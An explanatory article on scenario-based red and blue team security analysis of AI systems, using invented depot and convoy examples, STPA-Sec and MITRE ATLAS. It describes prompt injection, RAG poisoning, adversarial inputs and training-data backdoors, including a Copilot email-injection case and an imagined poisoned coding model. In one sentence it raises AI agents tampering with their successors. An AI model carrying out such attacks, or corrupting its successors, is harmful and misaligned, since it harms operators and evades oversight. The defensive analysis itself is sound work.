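# Scenario-based red and blue team methods for security analysis of AI systems

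## What red and blue teams do with a scenario

Scenario-based red and blue team analysis studies the security of an AI system by having a red team play an attacker and a blue team defend the system, both within a specified mission and chain of events. Armed forces and computer security specialists developed the method long before anyone applied it to AI. The analysis covers the whole setting in which an AI model is used, including the people who act on its output.

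An invented example shows why teams need to examine the whole system and not only the model. A fuel depot uses cameras and a vision model (software that recognises objects in images) to alert a guard whenever a vehicle approaches. The model detects 99 in 100 vehicles on a fixed set of test pictures. For two weeks, an attacker sends ordinary delivery vans to the gate at night, where they turn round and leave. The model detects every van, and each time a guard checks and finds nothing. In the third week, the guards mute the night alerts for vans, and the attacker arrives in a van and takes the fuel. The model detects that van too, and it would still score 99 in 100 on the test pictures.

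### The teams and their scenario

The system under test in this story consists of the cameras, the model, the alert software, the guards and the guards' habits. The trial on test pictures is a component benchmark, a fixed, repeatable test of one part of a system. It is cheap to run, and laboratories can compare their results on it, but it leaves out the guards.

A scenario specifies a mission, such as keeping a depot's fuel safe through the winter, along with a setting, an attacker, a defender and a sequence of events. These details affect how the attacker is likely to act. An attacker who can hire vans but cannot access the depot's computers will try to wear down the guards, whereas one who has the maintenance contractor's laptop will probably switch off the cameras. Analysts can choose the details systematically, using methods such as STPA-Sec, which works back from the losses an organisation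 cannot accept.

The red team plays the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the US government's standard definitions of security terms, defines a *red team* as having two tasks, to demonstrate the impact of successful attacks and to demonstrate what works for the defenders. People tend to forget the second task, which involves reporting which defences held as well as listing break-ins.

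The blue team is the group that designs, operates or defends the system under attack. NIST's *blue team* entry gives two definitions. In the first, the team typically defends over a significant period, in a representative operational context, and under rules that a neutral group helps to monitor. In the second, it reviews a customer's network and recommends repairs, often before any red team arrives. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) lists the blue team as an optional element. The depot example needed one because the weakness lay in how the guards adapted to two weeks of false alarms, which an exercise without defenders could not have shown.

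The white cell, or white team, is the neutral group that runs the exercise, sets the rules and judges the outcomes. NIST's *White Team* entry also lists choosing the metrics, drawing lessons afterwards and keeping the exercise from disrupting the defender's work among its duties. The white cell also handles adjudication, the procedure for deciding whether a move succeeds. Adjudication matters most for moves that nobody can carry out for real, such as stealing fuel from a depot. It can become the main dispute, as it did after Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise.

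### Four ways to attack an AI system

A red team needs to know how it can attack a system that contains AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for NIST, sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy has dozens of entries, but four broad classes are enough to follow most exercises.

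**Altered inputs** reach the model after training, through a camera, microphone or file upload. The attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong, often while a human would still get it right. Given an image *x*, a model *f* and a chosen wrong answer *t*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. One early method measures the change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, sometimes a garish one, that makes a vision model err when it comes into view. The change it makes to the image need not be small.

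Altered inputs also work in the physical world. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. Physical attacks are harder than editing a file because they have to survive changes of distance, angle and light. Criminals often use simpler methods that need no mathematics. In one case in the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring. A red team that tries only sophisticated attacks may therefore miss the ones its client will face.

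**Poisoned training data** affects the model earlier, while developers are still training it. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the model learns. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or change its answers in a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a subtler variant in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model, so the attacker needs access at both points. Suppose the depot's supplier trained its model on pictures in which vans with a yellow square on the door were labelled "empty road". The model could still detect 99 vehicles in 100 on the benchmark, because no test picture contains a yellow square. Attackers can also tamper with the model's parameters directly, for instance at a supplier.

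**Prompt injection** is text placed in an AI model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It mainly affects language models and happens while the system is in use. It is possible because an application joins its designer's trusted instructions and somebody else's untrusted text into a single input. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker controls something the application will fetch, such as a web page or a document, and doesn't need to interact with the application. If the depot used a language model to summarise delivery emails for the guards, an email could contain an instruction to list tonight's van as expected.

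**Theft of models or data** usually happens through a deployed model's query interface, which legitimate customers also use. By sending many queries and studying the answers, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, recover parts of that data, or learn enough about the model to imitate it. Attackers often use what they steal to prepare another attack. For example, researchers trained their own copy of the email protection model used by Proofpoint, a security company, and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

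Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary intrusions, such as a break-in to the server that runs a model, to older taxonomies of computer security, though they note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both ordinary intrusions and attacks specific to AI. An attacker has no reason to use only one kind. For example, an attacker can use a stolen password to reach the training data and poison it, creating a blind spot that lets a van through. An attack path is an ordered series of steps like this, from first access to the intended harm, and finding attack paths is most of what a red team does with a scenario.

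### From Cold War games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, when the red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and the blue team stood for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran such simulations for the government.

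Computer security then borrowed the idea. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, pioneered red teams in the 1980s by having independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same.

Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise the US Department of Defense held in June 1997, made the case to senior officials. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) is the fullest public reconstruction and is based on declassified documents. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies towards those states. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses. The first phase of the scenario was a coordinated attack on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities. The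 second targeted the military's telephone, fax and computer networks, starting with Pacific Command. In a third, physical phase, which the public learned of only from the later document releases, role-players hijacked a ship, and the crisis team had to deal with attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii and with four civilian hostages.

The red team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. According to SC Magazine's summary of the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of the episode, the team broke into the National Military Command Center on the first day and the department's entire network within four days. Many machines had trivial passwords or none. The red team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said afterwards that his side had the blue team on the defensive by the third day and had used only about 30% of what it could have.

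This testimony warrants some caution because much of it comes from members of the red team, who also campaigned for the release of the records, and the official briefing slides remain heavily redacted. The red team did penetrate military networks, but the documents present the attacks on the power grid as fictional events. The exercise helped lead the department to set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command, in December 1998, although a real intrusion a few months after the exercise also pushed it in that direction.

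A Marine Corps general who observed the exercise reported that the defenders had difficulty telling criminal activity from a directed attack, so they could not easily decide whether the police or the military should respond. A scan of the department's computers would not have revealed this problem, because it emerged only when officials had to decide what to do about an attacker with a plan.

Red teaming is defined differently in AI. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in the field had heard of red teaming unless they came from the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, then defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, such as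 harmful or discriminatory outputs. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar definition in their NIST glossary. Unlike the older definition of a red team, the AI definition doesn't mention demonstrating what works for the defenders.

Feffer and colleagues examined six published red-teaming cases, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4. The attackers were experts picked by the developers, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or other language models. Goals were often as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Evaluators with little time tended to return to whatever kind of bad output was easiest to produce, which left the harder kinds unexplored. One case led to the release of 38,961 recorded attacks. These are useful for testing other models, but the dataset doesn't include a defender who might have noticed repeated attempts.

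"AI red teaming" now has two meanings. It more commonly means probing a model for outputs it should not produce, such as instructions for building a bomb, often with no blue team and no mission. In the older sense, a red team plays an attacker against an organisation that relies on AI. For example, the red team might play a fraudster who tries to get the purchasing department's AI assistant to pay a false invoice before the accountant notices. That exercise has to include an accountant, because the result depends on whether the accountant notices in time. Probing is quick, covers a lot of ground, and can start before anyone has built a product around the model. Majumdar and colleagues think the field focuses too narrowly on probing.

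### Four formats, and what is real in each

A red team exercise should reflect real-world conditions, according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. Formats differ in which conditions they reflect and how faithfully. Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually disclosed the costs of crowd workers but not those of expert teams, so it is safer to compare formats by the kinds of effort they involve than by cost.

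| Format | Input | Output | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wargame | A system design, roles, rules for judging moves | Attack paths and proposed countermeasures | Low: specialists' time to prepare and play |
| Tabletop discussion | The story of an incident, a series of injects, the organisation's own plans | Gaps in plans, authority and communication | Low: some hours of staff time, plus preparation |
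| Live exercise | Working equipment, crews, a site, safety rules | Observed failures and recoveries in the field | High: equipment, site, crews and long planning |
| Simulated environment | Working software, a model network or workplace, attack tasks | Logs, and success rates over many runs | High to build, low for each further run |

In a paper wargame, red and blue take turns attacking and defending a system that may exist only as a design, and the white cell or a set of rules determines the outcome of each move. Because nothing has to run, players can examine a system before anyone builds it and try attacks that would be illegal or ruinous in practice. The drawback is that a move's success depends on someone's judgment rather than a test on a running system.

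In a tabletop discussion, the people who actually hold the relevant posts talk through their response to a fictional attack, using their real plans. A facilitator presents the attack through injects, which are events or pieces of information introduced during the exercise, such as a doubling of the model's error rate, a call from a journalist or a supplier who is not answering. Often there is no live red team, because the organisers have written its moves in advance. The format is good at revealing misunderstandings, such as two departments each expecting the other to switch the system off, but it cannot show whether the switch works.

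Live exercises use real equipment, real operators and real terrain or networks, and the red team carries out at least some of its attacks. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that it sponsored a red team in every exercise it took part in, but that exercise authorities seldom let troops experience realistic cyber effects. A unit can therefore complete a live exercise without learning how it would fight with its networks down.

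A simulated environment runs real software in artificial surroundings. The best-known kind is the cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. Others imitate an office, with invented colleagues, emails and bank accounts. Simulation suits AI systems unusually well because the language model being tested can be the same one a real company would use, and the organisers can reset the environment and repeat the same attack many times. However, they have to simulate the people involved and what those people might do, such as muting an alert.

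## Building a scenario: from losses to attack paths

All four formats start with a scenario, and writing one takes several kinds of knowledge. Commanders or managers know what the mission is for, engineers know how the system works, and intelligence analysts know who might attack it. The writers first identify the mission and its unacceptable losses. They then define the system boundary, the threat model, the attack paths and the defender's means, and finally set rules for stopping the exercise and judging the result.

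An invented example shows how the steps fit together. An army unit sends fuel and food by road to a forward base every second day. An AI assistant built on a language model reads road reports, patrol logs and weather forecasts, then proposes three ranked routes with a short reason for each. A human planner approves one and sends the order to the convoy commander. Local haulage contractors, who drive the roads daily, file many of the road reports through a web page.

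### Mission, losses and boundary

The people responsible for the mission have to say what it is for and which losses would be unacceptable. *Security Engineering* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Department of Defense, describes a meeting for gathering this information, called the War Room. Security analysts lead it, and designers, commanders, operators and maintenance technicians answer their questions. The group writes down the mission as a task and the larger purpose it serves, then agrees on what would count as success, failure and an unacceptable loss. The analysts also ask what people would do if something stopped working.

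Horowitz and colleagues applied this to a small reconnaissance drone, working with two commanders, two designers and one analyst. The designers said a drone without GPS could fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. The commanders said the mission would fail without video and they might have to send soldiers to look instead. The integrity of the video feed therefore became the top priority, although analysts who had studied only the electronics could easily have started with the GPS.

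In the convoy example, the mission is to deliver fuel and food every second day so that the forward base can keep operating. The commander ranks three losses: convoy crews die or are injured (L1), the base runs out of fuel (L2), and the enemy obtains the unit's route plans (L3). If nobody names the losses, the red team might spend a week getting the assistant to write obscene route descriptions, which would embarrass the supplier but wouldn't disrupt deliveries.

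Engineers and operators supply the system boundary. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies safety analysis to AI, draws the boundary around the parts that designers, developers or automated agents have some control over. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, recommend starting a security assessment with an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of data sources, training data, model versions, software and interfaces. The convoy unit's boundary includes the assistant, its document store, the contractors' web page, the planner and the radio link to the vehicles. The roads, the weather and the enemy are outside it. A boundary around the model alone would leave out the web page, which is the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

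### The threat model

Intelligence staff, or threat analysts in a company, supply the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access, resources and limits. In the convoy scenario, the attacker is a local armed group of ten people that wants to stop fuel reaching the base. A contractor has told the group that the unit uses an AI assistant and that road reports feed into it. The group has never seen the model and can't get into the military network. It also doesn't want to expose its informant, so it won't file false reports in his name.

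What a red team can try depends heavily on its knowledge and access. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a range from full knowledge of a model's internals to only having access to the physical place where the system collects its data. A "white-box" attacker, who knows the internals, can calculate which input will produce a wrong answer, while a "black-box" attacker sees only inputs and outputs and has to find one by experiment. The armed group has even less information, because it never sees the assistant's answers and can only watch which road the lorries take.

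In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret tampering with advanced AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare attackers by motivation, skill, resources, access and the penalties they risk. States have skill and money but must weigh the diplomatic consequences of discovery. Company insiders already have access but risk prosecution, while terrorist groups are mostly limited to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne also include AI agents that might tamper with their own successors, though they think current models probably lack the ability.

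Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker's resources with a scale borrowed from the RAND Corporation. At the lowest relevant level, an attacker has about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. The next level has about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, and the highest has 1,000 people for several years and nearly $1 billion. If the red team announces during play that it has bribed a senior engineer at the assistant's supplier, the white cell can use these figures to check whether the attacker could plausibly have done so.

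Without a threat model, the red team tends to give itself new abilities as it needs them, and an attacker with unlimited abilities always wins. A narrow threat model can also mislead, because it may rule out the attack a real enemy would choose. Organisers can guard against this by playing the scenario twice, once with an attacker who knows the whole system and once with an attacker who knows only what an outsider could learn.

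### Working back from losses with STPA-Sec

In 2013, Young and Leveson published STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), an adaptation of the safety engineering method STPA. Horowitz and colleagues explain that the underlying theory treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when a system fails to keep its parts and their interactions within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) argues that the same design flaws lead to accidents and attacks, so that one fix may prevent both.

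The analysis has four stages, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) advises analysts to take in order.

**Losses and hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are at their worst, according to the definition in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The convoy unit has three:

- H1: a convoy is on a road where an ambush could be waiting. In the worst case, the enemy is there (L1, L2).
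- H2: no convoy can reach the base while its fuel is low. In the worst case, the base also comes under attack (L2).
- H3: someone outside the unit can read the route plans. In the worst case, that person works for the enemy (L1, L3).

A hazard is something the unit can prevent. The unit can choose which roads its lorries use, even though it has no control over where the enemy waits. Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, which is a rule the system must obey. For H1, the constraint is that no convoy may be on a road where an ambush could be waiting. The unit might apply this by using only roads that a patrol has checked within the last six hours.

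**Control structure.** Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. In the convoy unit, the commander sets priorities for the planner, the planner sends orders to the convoy commander, and the convoy commander directs the drivers. Vehicle positions, patrol logs and road reports come back up. Officially, the assistant only advises the planner. But if the planner approves the assistant's first choice nine times in ten without opening the reports, the assistant is in effect choosing the road, and the diagram should show that.

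**Unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analysts ask when it could create a hazard. Horowitz and colleagues give four possibilities: the action is missing, the action itself does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

| How the action is unsafe | The assistant proposes a route | The planner approves a route |
|---|---|---|
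| Missing | It omits the only road that patrols have checked (H1) | No approval comes while fuel runs low (H2) |
| Harmful in itself | It puts a road first because of a false report (H1) | The planner approves a road that nobody has checked (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | It ranks the roads before the evening patrol logs arrive (H1) | The planner approves a road before engineers inspect its bridge (H2) |
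| Too long or too short | It puts the same road first on every trip, so the enemy can predict it (H1) | An approval stays in force after a new warning (H1) |

*From Silos to Systems* divides a complete entry into five parts: the controller, the control action, the type of error, the context and the hazard. For example, the planner (controller) gives (type) approval for the northern road (action) when the only report that the road is clear comes from a single contractor's account (context), which can put a convoy in front of an ambush (hazard H1). The context matters most to a red team because it is the part an attacker can try to bring about.

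**Scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action. The enemy could file a false report that the northern road is clear. It could also jam the patrols' radios, so that the newest log in the document store is a day old and the assistant ranks the roads using outdated information.

The enemy could also fell trees across two of the three roads without tampering with the assistant. The contractors report the trees truthfully, the assistant correctly ranks the third road first, and the planner approves the only open road, where the enemy is waiting. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

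The rule about a patrol check within six hours would help against both the false report and the felled trees. Walsh and colleagues advise blue teams to prefer measures like this, which work across many scenarios. They also adapted the method for red teams and tried both versions in a wargame about a drone swarm. In the red version, the attackers choose which losses they want to cause, sketch what any such system would have to do, and look for unsafe control actions in the sketch. They then list the reconnaissance they would need to fill gaps in their knowledge.

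### Taking attack steps from MITRE ATLAS

STPA-Sec can show that a false road report would be dangerous, but the red team still has to find a way to plant one. Catalogues of known attacks help. The best known for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The project began in 2020 as a matrix of threats to machine learning, with Microsoft among the partners, according to CyberDefenders' online glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*.

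ATLAS has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as reconnaissance, initial access or theft of data. Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of achieving it. Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on. Most of an attacker's steps towards an AI system therefore resemble those of an ordinary intrusion.

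The catalogue also contains case studies, which list the steps of real attacks and exercises in order. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, has one about a Microsoft Azure service. A team gathered information about the target model, entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and copied them out by conventional means. It began the AI-specific attack only after that, using the stolen model to work out inputs for the deployed one.

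Each technique has a label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. A red team with little time might start with the "Realized" techniques.

The armed group can combine several entries into one attack. It first steals a contractor's password, which gives it a valid account. It then writes a false road report that the assistant is likely to retrieve. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the document store for relevant texts and adds them to the model's input. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry describes placing false or misleading content in such a store so that it comes up for a particular query.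 MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers writing the content itself, and notes that the technique abuses the user's trust in the system. The report can be a plain statement, such as "Northern road clear, bridge repaired, no delays", with no hidden instruction.

In August 2024, according to PromptRiskDB, researchers from the security company Zenity showed a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant that adds incoming emails to its searchable store. They sent a user an email containing the attacker's bank details and a prompt injection, and wrote it so that it would come up when the user looked for bank details to make a transfer. As with the convoys, the attack could do harm only if a person acted on the answer.

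MITRE is also turning parts of the catalogue into software that red teams can run. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that carry out prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model.

### Starting from losses or from known attacks

Analysts who start from a catalogue work in the opposite direction to STPA-Sec. They list the system's components, look up which techniques apply to each, and ask what damage could follow. Harguess and Ward recommend this order for vulnerability assessments. It is quick and rests on evidence, since published research or a documented incident supports every technique in ATLAS. It also helps a red team that knows ordinary networks well but has never attacked a language model.

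A catalogue of past attacks necessarily lags behind new systems. MITRE added a large batch of techniques against AI agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory, only in its September 2025 release, and added lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine to the next, a month later. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the phase of their project that ended in April 2026, and MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. A team that wrote its scenario a year ago should check the catalogue again before playing it. A team that looks up techniques one component at a time can also miss attacks that depend on how the components interact. An analyst going through AI techniques would probably never think of the felled trees, because that attacker sends no false data to the assistant.

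Starting from losses makes such attacks easier to find and lets a team set aside weaknesses that don't affect the mission. Teams can also do this before the system exists, when changes are cheap. Horowitz and colleagues cite estimates that 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety and security in a defence project come in its early stages.

However, the method depends on the people in the War Room, and a loss that nobody mentions won't appear in the analysis. The tables also grow quickly. Horowitz and colleagues list 19 control actions for one small drone, which gives 76 cells when each is combined with the four types of error. They wrote only "same as left" in many of those cells and put a question mark in two. Above all, STPA-Sec gives little idea of how hard an attack would be, so an analyst can write "the enemy alters the patrol log" without knowing whether anyone could do it.

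Horowitz and colleagues claim that methods based on known threats work for office software but are insufficient for systems that act on the physical world. Their drone example can't settle this, because the mission was hypothetical and they left the testing of their constraints to future work. In practice the two approaches work well together, because analysts can use the losses to decide where an attack path should end and the catalogue to help fill in the steps. Researchers on the same project also searched public databases of known vulnerabilities and found two in the drivers for the drone's GPS unit, which an attacker could exploit one after the other.

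### The defender's means and the end of the exercise

The blue team, or the staff it represents, supplies the list of defences. The list should cover what the defenders can see, what they are allowed to do and how long it takes them. In the convoy unit, a security officer can read the login records of the contractors' web page, but only on weekday mornings. The planner can radio a patrol and get an answer in about twenty minutes. Only the commander can recall a convoy that has already left. If the scenario omits these details, the white cell has to invent them during play and may give the blue team a security officer who monitors the records at all hours.

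The white cell writes the stopping rule and the success criteria from the losses the commander named. The convoy exercise might end when the planner orders a convoy onto the road with the ambush, when the blue team locks the stolen account, or after six simulated days. The red team succeeds only in the first case, so a false report that reaches the top of the assistant's list does not count as success if the planner rejects it. Without agreed criteria, both teams could claim victory, the red team because it fooled the assistant and the blue team because the fuel arrived.

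Harguess and Ward would judge a blue team by how well it detects or blocks an attack and a red team by whether it uncovers and demonstrates weaknesses that matter, so both teams can do well in the same exercise. They advise penetration testers, who attack selected parts of a real system, to agree on limits beforehand with everyone concerned and to use a replica where possible. This advice matters for the convoy unit because a false road report left in the live document store could mislead a planner the following week.

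### The arithmetic of an attack path

Teams often attach probabilities to an attack path to compare it with others. Suppose the armed group has a 0.5 chance of stealing a contractor's password. If it gets the password, it has a 0.6 chance of planting a report that moves the northern road to the top of the list. If the northern road is at the top, there is a 0.4 chance that the planner approves it. The chance that the whole path succeeds is

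0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12.

These are conditional probabilities: each assumes that the earlier steps have worked. The 0.4 is the probability that the planner approves the northern road once the assistant recommends it. It would be a mistake to use the planner's rate of choosing that road on an ordinary day, which might be only 0.1, because the attack has changed what the planner sees.

Suppose the blue team has a 0.3 chance of detecting the attacker at each step, independently of the other steps, and that detection stops the attack. The attacker then has a 0.7 chance of going undetected at any one step and a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 chance of going undetected at all three. The chance of succeeding without detection is 0.12 × 0.343, or about 0.04.

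The earlier figure depends heavily on the assumption that the three chances of detection are independent. If all three rely on the same security officer reading the same login records, an officer who misses the attacker once will probably miss him again. In the extreme case, the officer notices the attacker at every step or at none. The attacker then has a 0.7 chance of escaping detection overall, and the result is 0.12 × 0.7, or about 0.08. This is about twice the earlier figure, although the chance of detection at each step hasn't changed.

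The blue team also has to consider that the attacker can choose a path. Suppose the stolen password gives a 0.04 chance of success, jamming the radios 0.02 and felling the trees 0.15. The average is 0.07, but that would be the right measure only if the attacker picked a path at random. An attacker who knows the odds will fell the trees. If the unit improves its passwords and cuts the first figure to 0.01, the average falls to 0.06, but this attacker's chance of success stays at 0.15.

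An attacker who can try all three paths is even more likely to succeed. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.85), or about 0.20, if the attempts are independent and a failed one doesn't alert the defenders. If the paths lead to different losses, the analysts also have to weigh how bad each loss would be.

Most of these numbers are judgments. A team can measure some of them, for example by planting a false report in a copy of the system 200 times and counting how often the first proposal changes. But nobody has records of how often armed groups steal hauliers' passwords, so an expert has to guess. ATLAS doesn't provide these frequencies, because its labels record only whether a technique has ever worked. Small errors also compound. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.21.

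The calculation still helps the blue team decide what to do next. Halving any one of the three chances halves the result, so the team can work on whichever step is easiest to block. For the convoys, that may be the planner's approval, since a radio call to a patrol takes only twenty minutes.

### A path in two phases

Unlike the armed group, which never touches the assistant's model, a richer attacker might try to corrupt the model before the unit receives it. Banerjee and Aarne describe such attacks as a path with two phases. The attacker first gets into the developer's infrastructure through network intrusion, stolen credentials or an insider, and then interferes with the model's training, either to make the model worse ("sabotage") or to give it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker ("subversion").

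They illustrate this with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials, then study the filters that remove harmful training data. They fill public code repositories with examples that the filters will let through. The company trains its next coding model on them, and the model starts to insert subtle security flaws whenever it detects signs of American software. The company takes nine months to notice.

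Few teams could play this attacker from beginning to end. Banerjee and Aarne observe that conventional red teams are good at breaking into networks but usually know little about attacking machine learning, while machine learning specialists may lack the field skills of a state intelligence service. They therefore propose that the US government fund two kinds of exercise, and cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent. In the first, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems of AI companies. In the second, specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research or Trail of Bits would start from an assumed level of access and try to corrupt a model.

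The specialists would be estimating a conditional probability, the chance of corrupting the model once an attacker is inside. That makes the split reasonable, but it leaves the connection between the phases untested. If intruders set off an alarm in the first phase, the company might recheck its training data, and neither exercise would show whether it did. A smaller joint exercise with a few people from each side could test that connection.

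The specialists would work on isolated computers with copies of the training systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this makes the exercise less realistic, and they aren't sure it would still be realistic enough. In the first rounds, the red team would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one to find out how much protection a company needs before its blue team can detect and stop the attack.

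Some attackers can skip the first phase by publishing poisoned material and waiting for a developer to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attacker can't be sure that the documents will get past the filters or that their effect will survive later training. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to run a red team exercise for this kind of attack.

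The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. From the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or are designated as critical infrastructure. The government would classify the results and share only anonymised lessons among the participating companies. This would keep useful details from attackers but also prevent outside researchers from checking the findings.

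## Wargames on paper: attacking and defending a system design

In March 2026, Walsh and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) presented a drone-swarm wargame, a rare published case of a red team and a blue team attacking and defending the design of an AI system on paper. They wanted to know how well Blue could choose defences, and how far Red could get towards its goals, when both teams used systems theory. Their slides appear to be the only published account.

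The exercise responded to a finding from earlier SEI research, cited by Walsh and colleagues, that people who red-team generative AI concentrate on the model and seldom connect their attacks to real harm. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. The wargame returned to the older practice of attacking a whole system, in this case one with AI in several places.

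### The swarm and what each team knew

In the scenario, a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a military base. One operator can supervise the whole swarm because software makes most of the routine decisions. The operator tells an AI agent what to achieve, and the agent turns this into mission commands. The commands go through a tool server, which gives the agent access to the drones' flight and surveillance functions, and then to the flight control system that steers each drone. A vision model examines the sensor data and reports what it detects. The operator receives status reports and alerts.

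Older drone missions had a simpler chain of command. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017), an early application of STPA-Sec, divides a typical mission into three levels: a mission planner, an operator and a physical system. In the swarm, the agent and the vision model are between the operator and the aircraft, so an attacker can influence the operator by misleading either one.

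Blue had the complete design and analysed it with STPA-Sec. Red used the attackers' version of the method and had only black-box knowledge, so it had to work out what the drones' software did. Red favoured attacks that would succeed against many possible designs. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many people played on each team or who judged the outcomes.

### How Red inferred a design it had not seen

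Red took its method from Poh (2025), in *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures*, who developed it for engineers at the start of a project. The engineers first work out what a system must do to avoid accidents, and only later decide which part of the system will do it. Poh's example is air traffic management for small aircraft that carry passengers and cargo over a city:

1. The engineers draw a very rough diagram, with one box for air traffic management and others for the aircraft. They look for unsafe control actions, such as air traffic management failing to coordinate two aircraft that are about to collide.
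2. They ask how this could happen. For example, air traffic management might receive a warning but be too busy with other conflicts to act on it.
3. They turn the answer into requirements. The system must resolve every conflict it identifies, and must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage.
4. They work out which responsibilities, commands and feedback each requirement implies. To prevent collisions, something has to send aircraft new trajectories, receive their acknowledgements and consult an up-to-date picture of the airspace. Something also has to build that picture from the aircraft's positions and planned routes.

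The result is a "conceptual architecture", a diagram of responsibilities that does not specify who or what will carry them out. Finally, the engineers compare ways of assigning the responsibilities. For instance, a central controller could reroute all the aircraft, or the aircraft could reroute themselves.

An attacker watching the base from outside is in much the same position as an engineer starting a project, because each knows what the system is for but not how its parts are arranged. Red could therefore use the method up to the conceptual architecture. For alerts, Red might reason that a drone guarding a perimeter has to report intruders, so some part of the system must recognise them and store what it observed. Red might also infer that someone must specify what is worth reporting, and that the alerts must reach someone who can act on them.

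Red ended up with five responsibilities:

- determine the mission plan
- avoid obstacles and other aircraft
- translate the plan into actions
- direct the drone along its route while keeping it stable
- recognise and remember reportable information.

All five existed in Blue's system. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, since almost any surveillance drone has to plan a route, follow it without crashing and report what it finds. Walsh and colleagues also don't report whether Blue's system had functions that Red overlooked.

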